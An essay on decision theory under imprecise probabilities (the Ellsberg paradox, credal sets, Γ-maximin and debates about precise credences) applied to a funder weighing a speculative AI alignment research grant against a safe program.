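# Funding alignment research when its chance of success is known only as a range: imprecise probabilities and ambiguity-averse decision rules

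## Funding research whose odds of success are known only as a range

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Foundations and governments fund some of this work, including speculative projects that will probably fail but could matter a great deal if they succeed. A funder comparing such a project with a safer use of the same money would normally ask how likely it is to succeed, but often nobody can give a precise answer. The funder may be confident that the chance is between 0.1 and 10 percent but have no good reason to pick any figure within that range. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have developed several rules for choosing in this situation, and the rules lead to different decisions about whether to make the grant.

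An alignment agenda is a line of research united by a common method or aim, usually across many papers and often several organisations. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, a yearly survey of the field, sorted the work of 2025 into about 70 agendas. According to its *Methodology* (2025), some are tightly run and others have no leader.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small research organisation, is pursuing one of the more speculative alignment research agendas. Paul Christiano's *returning to arc* (2026) describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does in training, use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and use those predictions to train it better. The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks very likely. The second is that such explanations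 are not much harder to find than the phenomena themselves, and he gives that less than even odds. He estimates about a 10 percent chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers' labor obsolete.

That estimate comes from the person who runs the project and passed up other work to do so, so an outside funder might treat it as the top of the plausible range. Even unremarkable uncertainty about each step can make the bottom very low. Suppose the funder thinks an agenda has to clear three hurdles, and gives each one a chance between 10 and 46 percent if the earlier ones are cleared. Multiplying the three low figures gives 0.1 percent, and multiplying the three high ones gives just under 10 percent, about a hundred times as much.

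The usual way to compare a long shot with a safe grant is by expected value, the average of an option's possible results, each weighted by its probability. *Hits-Based Giving*, which describes the methods of the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, compares two $1 million grants. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. Since 10 percent of 5,000 is 500, the funder regards the two as equally promising.

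If the second grant's chance of success is known only to be between 0.1 and 10 percent, rather than exactly 10 percent, the grant prevents between 5 and 500 deaths in expectation. It could be as good as the first grant or a hundred times worse. Coefficient Giving concedes that in practice it cannot calculate expected value precisely. In 2016, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it said it was open to work more than 90 percent likely to fail, provided the expected value was high enough. But that description fits both a project with a 9 percent chance of success and one with a 0.1 percent chance, and if success would bring the same benefit, their expected values differ by a factor of ninety.

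### Risk and ambiguity

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. With risk, people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records, as with insurance. With uncertainty, they lack that knowledge, generally because the situation is too unusual to belong to any such group. An alignment agenda is close to a pure case of uncertainty. For example, there is no record of many earlier attempts to explain the workings of superhuman AI from which to calculate a success rate.

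Most later writers call Knight's second category "ambiguity", because "uncertainty" in ordinary speech covers both categories. Knight thought the distinction made no difference to how someone acts when facing a single isolated decision. He wrote that such a person expresses the hunch as a fraction, so many successes in so many trials, and then feels the same way about it as about any other probability.

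Forty years later, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg described a choice in which many people don't do this. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You can bet on the color of one ball drawn at random.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
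| II: black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III: red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV: black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People commonly choose bet I over II and bet IV over III. Each choice is easy to understand, because the odds of winning are known for I (30 in 90) and IV (60 in 90). But no assignment of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who prefers I to II because it offers a better chance of winning must think red is more likely than black. Someone who prefers IV to III for the same reason must think "black or yellow" is more likely than "red or yellow", and since yellow appears in both, they must think black is more likely than red.

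The pattern also violates the sure-thing principle, which is central to the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice. The principle is that a choice between two options should not depend on what they pay in circumstances where both pay the same. I and II both pay nothing on yellow, and III and IV both pay $100 on yellow. The two pairs are otherwise identical, so anyone who takes I over II should take III over IV.

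Ellsberg gathered his answers under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", so they show little about how common the pattern is. Laboratory studies have since found it often, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) cites some experiments in which it was rarer than its reputation suggests. The entry also reports a deflationary explanation, that people suspect whoever offers the bet has an advantage over them and avoid bets where this is possible. Funders have grounds for a similar suspicion, since applicants know more about their own agenda than the funder does. Ellsberg's report has force because of how people reacted when he showed them that their choices conflicted with the axioms. Some corrected their choices, but a number of thoughtful people who knew the axioms well went back over their reasoning and kept theirs, including Savage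 when Ellsberg last tested him.

Ellsberg concluded that people were responding to the quality of the information behind the likelihoods, which he called ambiguity, as well as to the size of the prizes and the likelihood of winning them. Ambiguity depends on how much information there is, what type it is, how reliable it is, and how far it agrees. It can stay high even when evidence is plentiful if that evidence conflicts, as when well-informed experts differ widely. Ellsberg's examples of what he expected people to find ambiguous included the results of research and development and the performance of a new president.

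Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown odds when the two are otherwise comparable. It is easy to confuse with risk aversion. A funder who turns down a known 1 percent chance of 100 units of good in favor of 1 unit in hand is averse to risk rather than ambiguity, because she knows the odds. To keep the two attitudes apart, suppose from here on that the funder is neutral about risk, so that she goes by expected value alone when she knows the odds.

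### Credal sets

A probability function assigns a probability to every possible outcome. The terms of Ellsberg's experiment rule out many probability functions but leave more than one. In every function that remains, red has probability 1/3, black has a probability from 0 to 2/3, and yellow has the rest. The set of probability functions that a person's evidence leaves open is a credal set, a term from the philosopher Isaac Levi, and a degree of belief that takes this form is an imprecise credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the person's state of belief to that of a committee whose members each have exact opinions. In Ellsberg's experiment, the members would all agree on the probability of red but disagree on black.

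A set of whole probability functions keeps information that a list of ranges, one for each color, would lose. The probabilities of black and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3, but whatever one gains, the other loses. The bettor can therefore be sure that "black or yellow" has probability 2/3, which cannot be worked out from the two ranges alone.

Each function in the set gives every bet an expected value. The smallest of these is the bet's lower expected value and the largest is its upper expected value. For the bet on red both are $33.33, and for "black or yellow" both are $66.67. The expected value of the bet on black ranges from $0 to $66.67, and that of "red or yellow" from $33.33 to $100. Anyone who ranks the bets by their lower expected values will prefer red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", the pair of choices Ellsberg repeatedly observed.

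*Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) gives an example closer to the funder's problem. A coin lands heads with a probability between 28 and 70 percent. One bet pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, so its expected value lies between 2.28 and 2.70. Another pays 2.35 whatever happens. The first bet is better if the probability of heads is above 35 percent, and the second is better if it is below. Among all six bets Troffaes considers, the one with the highest expected value changes twice as the probability of heads rises, at 40 percent and at two thirds. Someone who picks one probability from the range just to have a number is therefore, in effect, choosing the best bet arbitrarily.

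Maximizing expected value requires a single probability function. A donor with imprecise credences has a set of them, so she has no single expected value to maximize and needs a different decision rule. Mogensen (2019) makes this point in *Maximal cluelessness* about donors choosing between charities. Whether a donor should first have reduced the set to one function is a separate dispute.

### One grant, two options

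A hypothetical funder has a fixed budget and two ways to spend it. Spending it on an established program would produce 1 unit of good for certain. Spending it on a speculative alignment agenda would produce 100 units if the agenda succeeds and nothing if it fails. The funder's evidence is consistent with any probability of success from 0.1 to 10 percent.

The expected value of the agenda is its success probability times 100 units. This ranges from 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 units, a tenth of what the established program delivers, to 0.1 × 100 = 10 units, ten times what the program delivers. The break-even probability, at which the two options have equal expected value, is the value of the safe option divided by the value of success, which here is 1 percent.

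The example leaves out partial success and fixes the value of success at 100 units, so that only the odds are ambiguous. For real agendas, that value is as hard to estimate as the odds. Real established programs are also less certain than the one in the example. Mogensen's own case is the distribution of malaria nets, whose indirect effects on population and politics he thinks are too obscure for precise probabilities. The example also leaves out the possibility that the research does harm. Finally, the 100 units must count only good that would not have happened without the grant, and the gap between an agenda's success and the good it adds can be large. Christiano gives a 10 percent chance of success, but he expects ARC's work over the next few years to cut the risk of an AI takeover by only about a fiftieth, for instance from 20 percent to 19.6.

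For any rule there are three possible verdicts. The rule requires the grant if the agenda is the only choice it allows, forbids the grant if the established program is the only choice it allows, and permits the grant if it allows either. These are the main candidates:

- Γ-maximin: choose the option with the highest lower expected value.
- Maximality: an option is permitted unless some single alternative has higher expected value under every probability function in the credal set.
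- E-admissibility: an option is permitted only if it has the highest expected value under at least one probability function in the set. Mogensen calls this the liberal rule.
- Interval dominance: an option is ruled out only if its upper expected value lies below another option's lower expected value.
- The Hurwicz rule, or α-maximin: score each option by α times its upper expected value plus (1 − α) times its lower, and choose the highest score.
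- Minimax regret: find the most that each option could fall short of the best available option under any function in the set, and choose the option for which that figure is smallest.
- The smooth ambiguity model: give each function in the set a weight, and average the expected values after a transformation that makes low ones count for more.

For many grants, the funder can ignore the differences between these rules. If success is worth 2,000 units instead of 100, the agenda's expected value ranges from 2 to 200, compared with 1 for the established program. Every rule on the list then requires the grant, because the agenda's lowest expected value is above 1, any mixture of 2 and 200 is also above 1, and a funder who backs the agenda has nothing to regret under any probability function in the set. If success is worth only 5 units, the range is 0.005 to 0.5, so the agenda is worse than the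 established program under every function, and every rule forbids the grant.

The break-even probability explains both results. It is 0.05 percent when success is worth 2,000 units, which is below the funder's range, and 20 percent when success is worth 5 units, which is above it. The rules can disagree only when the break-even probability lies inside the range. For a range of 0.1 to 10 percent, that requires success to be worth between 10 and 1,000 times as much as the established program.

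However wide her range of odds, a funder needs to choose a decision rule only if the range includes the break-even probability. Suppose success is worth 100 units and funding the agenda costs 1, so the break-even probability is 1 percent. If the funder can raise the bottom of her range from 0.1 to 2 percent while the top stays at 10, the agenda is worth at least 2 units and she should fund it under every rule. A colleague whose range runs from 0.9 to 1.1 percent knows the odds far more precisely but still has to choose a rule, although a wrong decision would lose her at most 0.1 units in expectation. With the original range of 0.1 to 10 percent, funding the agenda could lose up to 0.9 units in expectation, and rejecting it could forgo up to 9.

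## Whether the range should be reduced to a single probability

A funder who could justifiably replace the range of 0.1 to 10 percent with one number would not need these special rules. She would multiply the number by 100 units and fund the agenda if the result was more than 1. Some philosophers think a rational person has a precise credence in everything, or should at least act as if she had one. Others think a range can be the most accurate statement of what her evidence supports. Whether the funder should settle on one number depends partly on why she has a range.

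### Where the range comes from

One reason is that people mean different things by success. Interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their behavior, is an example, and ARC's agenda belongs to its most ambitious branch. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes ARC's attempts to completely understand some tiny networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Large language models have billions or more. The largest network that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, and they failed to fully understand one with 432 despite substantial effort. Cammarata reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and he thinks the outlook for the field may be far better than he had feared.

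The two reports are compatible. Cammarata counts a neuron as understood if it has a recognizable function, such as responding to text about the Titanic, and he warns that the share of neurons with a single function depends on what the researcher counts as one thing. Hilton wants a full account of a whole network, and thinks ambitious researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding very complex models. A funder who asked both men for the chance that interpretability will succeed could get very different answers even if they agreed about every experiment. She can avoid some of this disagreement by specifying which result is worth 100 units. But if she picks a definition loose enough to make success likely, the result may be worth much less than 100 units.

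Experts also disagree about whether full understanding is worth pursuing. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully explain the mechanisms of neural networks. But in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team now favors work likely to help with AI safety within 18 months, along with new research that describes how models think at other levels of abstraction. Nanda and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse engineering a year before Anthropic's announcement.

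A funder considering an agenda like ARC's should lower her estimate when two well-resourced teams leave neighboring work, but it is hard to say by how much. Lindsey's reasons are partly about urgency. Anthropic needs to investigate real misbehavior by its models, and newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch less. A team could drop a long-term project for reasons like these even if it was promising.

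Other recent evidence raises the estimate. In 2026 AI systems solved several mathematical problems that had been open for decades. A funder might have based her estimate on how often human researchers solve theoretical problems of comparable difficulty, but that record is now a poor guide to what researchers can do with AI. It isn't clear what should replace it. Mathematicians can check a proof, but there is no agreed test for whether someone has explained a neural network. ARC also has to succeed before superhuman AI overtakes its researchers, and the AI progress that could speed up its work may leave it less time.

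The funder has no agreed reference class, meaning a group of past cases similar enough to supply a success rate. She could compare the agenda with earlier alignment agendas, long shots in basic science, or open problems in mathematics, and each comparison would give a different rate.

### The case for keeping the range

Someone who gives a range might have a precise credence that she can't report exactly, or her credence might not be a single number at all. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, illustrates the first case with someone who has five seconds to say how likely it is that 1,000 fair coin tosses will produce 425 heads. He compares that person to someone weighing a marble on an imperfect scale, and a person with no exact credence to someone weighing a cloud, which has no exact boundary. Isaac Levi, who drew this distinction, used "imprecise" only for the first case and called the second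 "indeterminate". Most philosophers now use "imprecise credence" for the second.

Levi thought that a cloudy credence can be rational, because the available evidence sometimes makes any exact figure unwarranted and arbitrary. The philosopher James Joyce similarly holds that when evidence is incomplete, imprecise or equivocal, as it often is, a person's opinions should be too. The general idea is that a credence should have the same character as the evidence behind it, which Lyon calls the character matching principle. He finds the principle plausible and assumes it, but says he knows of no arguments for or against it. A philosopher who doesn't share the intuition therefore has little reason to accept the principle.

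The amount of evidence someone has does not determine whether her credence is precise. Rinard (2013) points out in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that someone with no evidence should give exactly 50 percent to the claim that a fair coin will land heads if tossed. She adds, crediting Miriam Schoenfield, that even a large body of evidence can be too complex to support an exact number. The funder is in that position because she has plenty of evidence about interpretability, but it conflicts, and she has no rule for weighing one part against another.

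In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that any single number would be arbitrary in such a case. His main example is whether work to pause AI development would raise or lower the risk of an existential catastrophe. A pause could give alignment researchers time to catch up, or it could hold back only the developers who care about safety. Someone might think about this for a long time and still be unable to say which effect is more likely, without believing that the two are equally likely. If forced to guess, she might say that a pause would lower the risk. DiGiovanni argues that making this guess doesn't mean she believes it, because it goes beyond what her evidence supports.

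A funder with a precise credence and a funder with a range can respond differently to a little more evidence. Suppose the first funder gives the agenda exactly a 1 percent chance, which makes it look as good as the established program. She then learns of a minor result that is 1.1 times as likely if the agenda will succeed as if it will fail. Her credence rises to about 1.1 percent, and she must now prefer the agenda. The second funder has the full range. The same result raises it from 0.1–10 percent to about 0.11–10.9 percent, which leaves her as unsure as before about which to fund.

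Philosophers call the second funder's reaction insensitivity to mild sweetening, and DiGiovanni thinks it is often right. In his example, an open letter calling for a pause grows from about 34,000 signatures to 40,000. This is some evidence for a pause, but not enough to give a view to someone who had no idea whether a pause would help. A defender of precise credences can reply that the first funder isn't being rash, because at break-even she expects to lose nothing by choosing either option, so even slight evidence is a good enough reason to pick one.

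### Averaging over the range

The funder can reduce the range to a single probability by weighting each value by how plausible she finds it. These weights are called a prior, and the weighted average of the values is her overall probability of success. If she gave half the weight to 10 percent and half to 0.1 percent, for example, her overall probability would be 5.05 percent.

The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which spreads the weight evenly from 0.1 to 10 percent. Its average is also 5.05 percent, so the agenda is worth 5.05 units. But this prior puts about 91 percent of its weight above 1 percent, which is strange for someone who takes 0.1 percent seriously. A log-uniform prior instead gives equal weight to equal ratios, so 0.1 to 1 percent gets as much weight as 1 to 10 percent. For a range from a to b, its average is (b − a) / ln(b/a). Here that is 0.099 / 4.605, or about 2.15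 percent, so the agenda is worth about 2.15 units.

A funder with a log-uniform prior over the range should calculate expected value from the prior's mean, which is about 2.15 percent. Someone thinking in orders of magnitude might instead pick the geometric midpoint, 1 percent, which is ten times the bottom of the range and a tenth of the top. That figure is the prior's median. Using it would make the agenda worth 1 unit, the same as the established program and less than half of the agenda's expected value under the prior. Probabilities above 1 percent have only half the prior's weight but supply about 1.95 of the mean's 2.15 percentage points.

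All the averages so far favor the agenda, but a different way of spreading the weight evenly favors the established program. DiGiovanni uses an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 unit long. The chance that a side is at most half a unit is 1/2 if you spread your credence evenly over the possible lengths, but 1/4 if you spread it evenly over the possible areas of a face. The description of the factory gives no reason to choose length over area.

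The same thing happens if the funder restates the range as "one chance in N", with N between 10 and 1,000. Spreading the weight evenly over N gives an average success probability of ln(100) / 990, or about 0.47 percent. The agenda is then worth less than half as much as the established program.

| How the funder gets one number | Success probability | Agenda's expected value | Against the program's 1 unit |
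|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior over the probability | 5.05% | 5.05 units | better |
| Log-uniform prior | 2.15% | 2.15 units | better |
| Geometric midpoint | 1% | 1 unit | equal |
| Uniform prior over N, in "one chance in N" | 0.47% | 0.47 units | worse |

DiGiovanni also notes that a person could apply the midpoint method to the individual estimates behind a range instead of the range itself. For the agenda with three hurdles, each with a chance between 10 and 46 percent, the midpoint for each hurdle is 28 percent and the product is about 2.2 percent. If the funder described the same agenda as two hurdles, with the same overall range, the product would be 3.0 percent. With ten hurdles it would be 1.3 percent. The product approaches 1 percent as she divides the work into more hurdles, even though the agenda hasn't changed.

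These results show that the funder can't get a prior just by treating all the values alike, because there are several ways to do that and they lead to opposite decisions. They don't establish that she should keep the whole range, since she might still have good reasons to prefer one prior to another. The uniform prior over N puts about 91 percent of its weight on probabilities below 1 percent, so it is as lopsided as the uniform prior over the probability, but in the other direction. If she could justify rejecting both, the more moderate methods would favor the grant, but that justification would have to come from evidence about the agenda.

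### Fragility instead of imprecision

Lewis, in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, thinks that people usually do have some evidence about which parts of their range are more plausible. He might think the chance of rain tomorrow could be 5 percent or 70 percent, but he would also have some impression of which is more reasonable. He concedes that if someone had no idea which parts of her range were more plausible, she could rationally leave a comparison unsettled. But he thinks this rarely happens, and that it is better to combine rough impressions into an imperfect prior than to throw them away.

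DiGiovanni answers that choosing exact weights for the probability functions in the credal set raises the same difficulty as choosing a single probability. Each function already represents one way of weighing all the considerations. If the funder can't say which way is best, DiGiovanni doesn't see what a further set of exact weights would describe. Her intuitions about the weights may also conflict, or be biased in an unfamiliar field. She can treat them as evidence without letting them reduce her credence to a single number.

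The funder can use a partial judgment about the weights without specifying a complete prior. Suppose she can defend only the claim that there is at least a one-in-four chance that the agenda's probability of success is 4 percent or higher. That quarter of the weight contributes at least 1 percentage point to the average, and the rest contributes at least 0.075, because nothing in the range is below 0.1 percent. Her average is therefore above the break-even point of 1 percent, however she divides the remaining weight. Partial judgments like this could settle many grants. But if she can defend only the claim that the average lies between 0.47 and 5.05 percent, the grant remains unsettled, because the range has narrowed from a hundredfold to about elevenfold but still includes 1 percent.

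Lewis offers another explanation of why a single number feels wrong. A credence is fragile if further evidence or thought would probably change it, and resilient if it would not. A 50 percent credence that a fair coin will land heads is resilient. A 2 percent credence in an alignment agenda may be just as precise but much more fragile, because a week of reading could move it to 0.5 or 6 percent. On this view, the funder is uncomfortable because her estimate is fragile, not because she lacks one. She should act on 2 percent if she must decide immediately, but investigate first if she has time and a realistic prospect of improving the estimate.

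Fragility explains why a funder would want to investigate further, but a funder with a range could want to as well. The two views differ when no further investigation is possible. Lewis imagines spending a thousand years on a question and ending with the same estimate and the same uncertainty. He thinks he should then act on his best guess. DiGiovanni thinks a range could remain even then, because the uncertainty might come from not knowing how to weigh the evidence.

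Adam Elga has argued for precise credences by considering bets that someone with imprecise ones might turn down, but Lewis relies more on forecasters' records. In December 2017 a forecasting website asked whether any EU member state other than the UK would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before 2019. Lewis knew almost nothing about the politics of most of the 27 countries, and he answered 10 percent. None of them scheduled one, and his Brier score, which measures the gap between forecasts and outcomes, was 0.02. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.5. Across all his forecasts he averaged about 0.23, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions. Lewis thinks a person who gave only a wide range would have passed up bets that these rough guesses showed to be good.

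This is good evidence that rough guesses on hard questions contain information, but much weaker evidence that anyone can tell a 1 percent chance from a 0.1 percent chance. If the right forecast is 1 percent, someone who says 0.1 percent worsens their expected Brier score by only about 0.0002, and someone who says 10 percent worsens it by about 0.016. A forecaster could be wrong by a factor of ten about every unlikely event and still have an excellent score. If a funder overestimates the chance of success by that factor, a grant it values at 1 unit is worth only 0.1.

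DiGiovanni adds that nobody has tested forecasters on questions like those that matter for the far future. He cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of experts' political predictions fell toward chance about five years out. He also points out that giving a range differs from picking a number at random, so the fact that precise forecasts beat chance does not by itself count against imprecise credences.

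An experiment by Lyon suggests that funders should ask for both a range and a best guess. He asked 350 people recruited online to give a lower probability, an upper probability and a best guess for each of 30 events, all no more than about a month away. Averaging the best guesses with more weight on people who gave narrower ranges improved the Brier score by 7.6 percent compared with a simple average. Using the midpoints of the ranges instead of the best guesses, with the same weights, improved it by 4.8 percent. The width of a person's range therefore indicated how accurate they were, and their best guess contained information that the midpoint did not.

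That result may not carry over to very unlikely events. Lyon measured the width of a range by subtracting the lower probability from the upper one. By that measure the funder's range is fairly narrow, at 9.9 percentage points, even though its upper probability is a hundred times its lower one.

### The endpoints are vague too

Anyone who rejects a single number as arbitrary has to explain why the two ends of a range are better. The funder has no more reason to end her range at exactly 0.1 percent than at 0.08 or 0.13. DiGiovanni accepts this, but thinks a range with somewhat arbitrary ends is still less arbitrary than a single number.

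The funder might try to avoid the problem by widening her range to include every probability from 0 to 100 percent. Several philosophers, including Joyce, have recommended this for people who have no relevant evidence. Rinard argues that it is wrong even for them. Suppose one urn contains only green marbles and you know nothing about the colors in a second. You should be more confident of drawing green from the first urn than from the second. With a credal set, that means every function in the set gives a higher probability to green from the first urn. But if your range for the second urn includes 100 percent, some function gives green from that urn a probability of 100 percent, and it cannot give green from the first urn a higher one.

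Leaving 100 percent out of the range doesn't help. Rinard adds an urn with a million marbles, all green except one. You should also be more confident of drawing green from this urn than from the mystery urn, so every probability function must give green from the mystery urn a probability below 999,999 in a million. Even someone completely ignorant of the mystery urn's contents should therefore limit the range, because they should not be nearly certain of drawing green.

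A range from 0 to 100 percent would also prevent some kinds of learning. In another of Rinard's examples, either all the marbles in an urn are green or exactly a tenth of them are, and you start with the full range for "all green". You then draw a green marble. The standard method, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to update each probability function in the set separately. A function that started with probability x for "all green" now has x / (0.1 + 0.9x). Under this formula, 0 stays at 0, 1 stays at 1, and the values in between still fill the whole interval. Your range would be the same even after you drew four billion green marbles in a row.

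A narrower range does respond to evidence. Suppose the funder learns of a result that is ten times as likely if the agenda will succeed as if it will fail. By the same formula, her range moves from 0.1–10 percent to about 1–53 percent. Lewis warns that a narrower range can still barely move if the set includes probability functions that hardly respond to the evidence, and he sees no principled way to exclude them.

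Although the range must stop somewhere, Rinard thinks it has no exact stopping point. She compares the question to asking which shade on a color spectrum is the first that is not definitely red. Her solution is to interpret ranges more weakly, so that "between 0.1 and 10 percent" would mean only that the funder's credence is definitely not below 0.1 percent or above 10 percent. Some values in between could also be ruled out. Several ranges could then accurately describe the same state of mind, some more specifically than others.

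Lyon thinks credences are often vague because the evidence is vague. If someone tells you that an urn of 100 balls has "about 30" black ones, you should not respond with an interval that has exact ends. Much of what a funder hears is similarly vague, including Christiano's verdicts on the two assumptions behind ARC's plan. Lyon suggests making the credal set fuzzy, so that a probability function can belong to it to a greater or lesser degree. Rinard objects that this still leaves an exact endpoint, since there would have to be a lowest probability with any degree of membership. Lyon accepts that fuzzy sets are imperfect. He treats single numbers, ranges and fuzzy sets all as simplified models of a credence, each useful for different purposes. He quotes the philosopher David Christensen, who points out that Lake Champlain has no exact northern or southern edge, but that two latitudes still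 describe it much better than one.

Lewis thinks vague endpoints are a reason to prefer a single number, because two credal sets can seem equally reasonable but lead to different decisions, and averages are less sensitive to such small differences. In the running example, however, a decision based on the average is more sensitive than one based on the range. If Christiano's 10 percent is optimistic and the range should stop at 3 percent, the average under a log-uniform prior falls from 2.15 to 0.85 percent, and a funder using the average should reject the grant instead of making it. The range still includes the break-even probability.

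## Γ-maximin: judging a grant by its lowest expected value

A funder who keeps her full range of 0.1 to 10 percent can still compare options by their lowest expected values. This rule is called Γ-maximin, after a symbol statisticians use for the set of probability functions. If P is her credal set and E_p(a) is the expected value of option a under the function p, then under the rule she should choose the option with the largest min E_p(a), where the minimum is taken over every p in P. The agenda's lowest expected value is 0.1 units and the established program's is 1, so she should not make the grant under this rule.

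More generally, suppose success is worth V, the established program is worth S, and the lowest probability in the range is p. The agenda's lowest expected value is p × V, which is more than S only if p is greater than S/V, the break-even probability. The rule therefore requires the grant only when the whole range lies above the break-even probability. If the range starts at 0.1 percent, success would have to be worth more than 1,000 times as much as the established program.

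The top of the range does not affect this result. If the funder thought the chance of success was anywhere from 0.1 to 90 percent, the agenda would still score 0.1 units and she would have to reject it, yet she would fund an agenda with a known chance of 1.1 percent.

Γ-maximin is less extreme than plain maximin, which compares options by their worst outcomes. The worst outcome of a research grant is usually that it achieves nothing, so maximin would reject the agenda even if it had a 99 percent chance of success. Γ-maximin averages over success and failure under each probability function, then takes the lowest average. Troffaes points out that the two rules coincide for someone who is completely ignorant, because her credal set then includes functions that make the worst outcome certain.

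Γ-maximin can score each option with a different probability function, so when there are more than two options, it can select one that isn't the best at any probability. In Troffaes's example of the coin with a 28 to 70 percent chance of heads, it selects the bet that pays 2.35 whatever happens, even though at every probability of heads at least one other bet has an expected value of 2.40 or more. This can't happen when the funder has only two options. The established program, for example, is the better choice if the agenda's chance of success is below 1 percent.

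Γ-maximax ranks options by their upper expected values, so it requires making the grant, whose upper expected value is 10 units against 1 for the alternative. It disregards the bottom of the range, just as Γ-maximin disregards the top, and so ranks this agenda above one with a known 9 percent chance of success.

### What the axioms establish

The best-known foundation for Γ-maximin comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986; journal version 1989). They showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms ranks options by their lowest expected value. Most of the axioms are standard. For example, the person must be able to rank any two options and must not prefer one that gives a worse result in every circumstance. The two distinctive axioms are uncertainty aversion and certainty independence.

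An urn holds 100 red and black balls, of which between 25 and 75 are red. A bet that pays $100 if a red ball is drawn has a lowest expected value of $25, and so does the same bet on black, so someone using Γ-maximin is indifferent between them. If she flips a fair coin to decide which color to bet on, she has a 50 percent chance of having bet on whichever color is drawn, so this mixture has an expected value of $50 however many balls are red. Uncertainty aversion is the axiom that if she is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Here the mixture is better because the two bets hedge each other.

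Standard expected utility theory has a stronger independence axiom, which requires her ranking of two options to stay the same if she mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with any third option. Γ-maximin violates this axiom in the urn example. Mixing the bet on black with the bet on red raises its score from $25 to $50, but mixing the bet on red with itself changes nothing, so she is no longer indifferent. Certainty independence keeps the requirement only when the third option is a sure payment. If a coin flip gives her either her bet or a sure $10, both bets fall to $17.50, and she remains indifferent because a sure payment can't hedge either bet. Gilboa and Schmeidler think people will find this weaker axiom easier to accept, partly because a mixture with a fixed payment is easier to picture than a mixture with another bet.

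They prove that a person satisfies the axioms if and only if she ranks options by their lowest expected utility across some set of probability functions. This set is derived from her preferences, so it need not contain every function her evidence leaves open. Suppose the funder's evidence leaves open any chance of success from 0.1 to 10 percent, but she always chooses as if the range were 2 to 5 percent. She values the agenda at 2 units, funds it, and satisfies every axiom. A funder who uses the single figure of 2.15 percent also funds it and satisfies every axiom, since a set can have one member. The axioms alone therefore don't rule out the grant.

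Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, add the missing premise, an axiom they call Caution. They call a choice objectively rational if the person can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince her that it is wrong. In their model, she can convince others that one option is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good under every function in the set. That often leaves two options unranked, but she still has to choose. Caution says that if she can't convince others that an uncertain option is at least as good as a certain one, she should regard the certain one as at least as good. With this and their other axioms, the same set determines both what she can convince others of and what she chooses.

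Caution comes close to assuming the answer in the grant decision. The funder can't show that the agenda is at least as good as the established program, because the agenda is worse under every probability below 1 percent. Caution then requires her to treat the program as at least as good. A slightly stronger version, Default to Certainty, requires her to prefer it. Someone who doubts that she should reject the grant has the same reason to doubt the axiom. Gilboa and colleagues themselves describe Caution as a demanding assumption and say that the rule is extreme because Caution is.

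### Reasons to be cautious

The main attraction of Γ-maximin is that it gives the funder the highest guaranteed expected value. If the true probability is in her range, the established program is sure to provide 1 unit of expected value, while the agenda is sure to provide only 0.1. Troffaes describes this as a game against nature, in which an opponent chooses the probability function that is worst for the funder and Γ-maximin is her best strategy. But whether neural networks have findable explanations doesn't depend on which grant she makes, so the game illustrates the guarantee without giving her a reason to value it so highly.

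A better reason for caution may be that the program officer is spending other people's money. If she backs the established program, she can show her board what it will deliver. If she backs the agenda and it fails, she can't show that it was ever worth more than a tenth as much as the program. Donors might reasonably expect her to gamble only when she can show that the gamble is a good one. But she can't prove that the established program is the better choice either, because the agenda might be worth ten times as much, and a cautious rule requires proof only for choosing the agenda.

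If the agenda has a 10 percent chance of success, the people who would benefit from the research lose 9 units in expectation when a funder turns it down. Protecting donors from waste can therefore conflict with protecting people from a disaster. The cautious choice also depends on the baseline, because a funder who considers the state of the whole world may see the research as insurance.

Γ-maximin does better than some more permissive rules in a problem that Mogensen takes from Adam Elga. Suppose the chance of rain is between 10 and 80 percent. Bet A pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and bet B does the reverse. Together they guarantee a profit of $5, but taken alone each has a negative lower expected value, −$5 for A and −$7.50 for B. A bettor knows that a bookmaker will offer her A and then B. Under Γ-maximin, if she declines A, she will also decline B and gain nothing.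 If she accepts A, she will also accept B and be guaranteed the $5. If she thinks ahead, she therefore accepts both, whereas maximality would allow her to decline both.

### Pessimism and the bottom of the range

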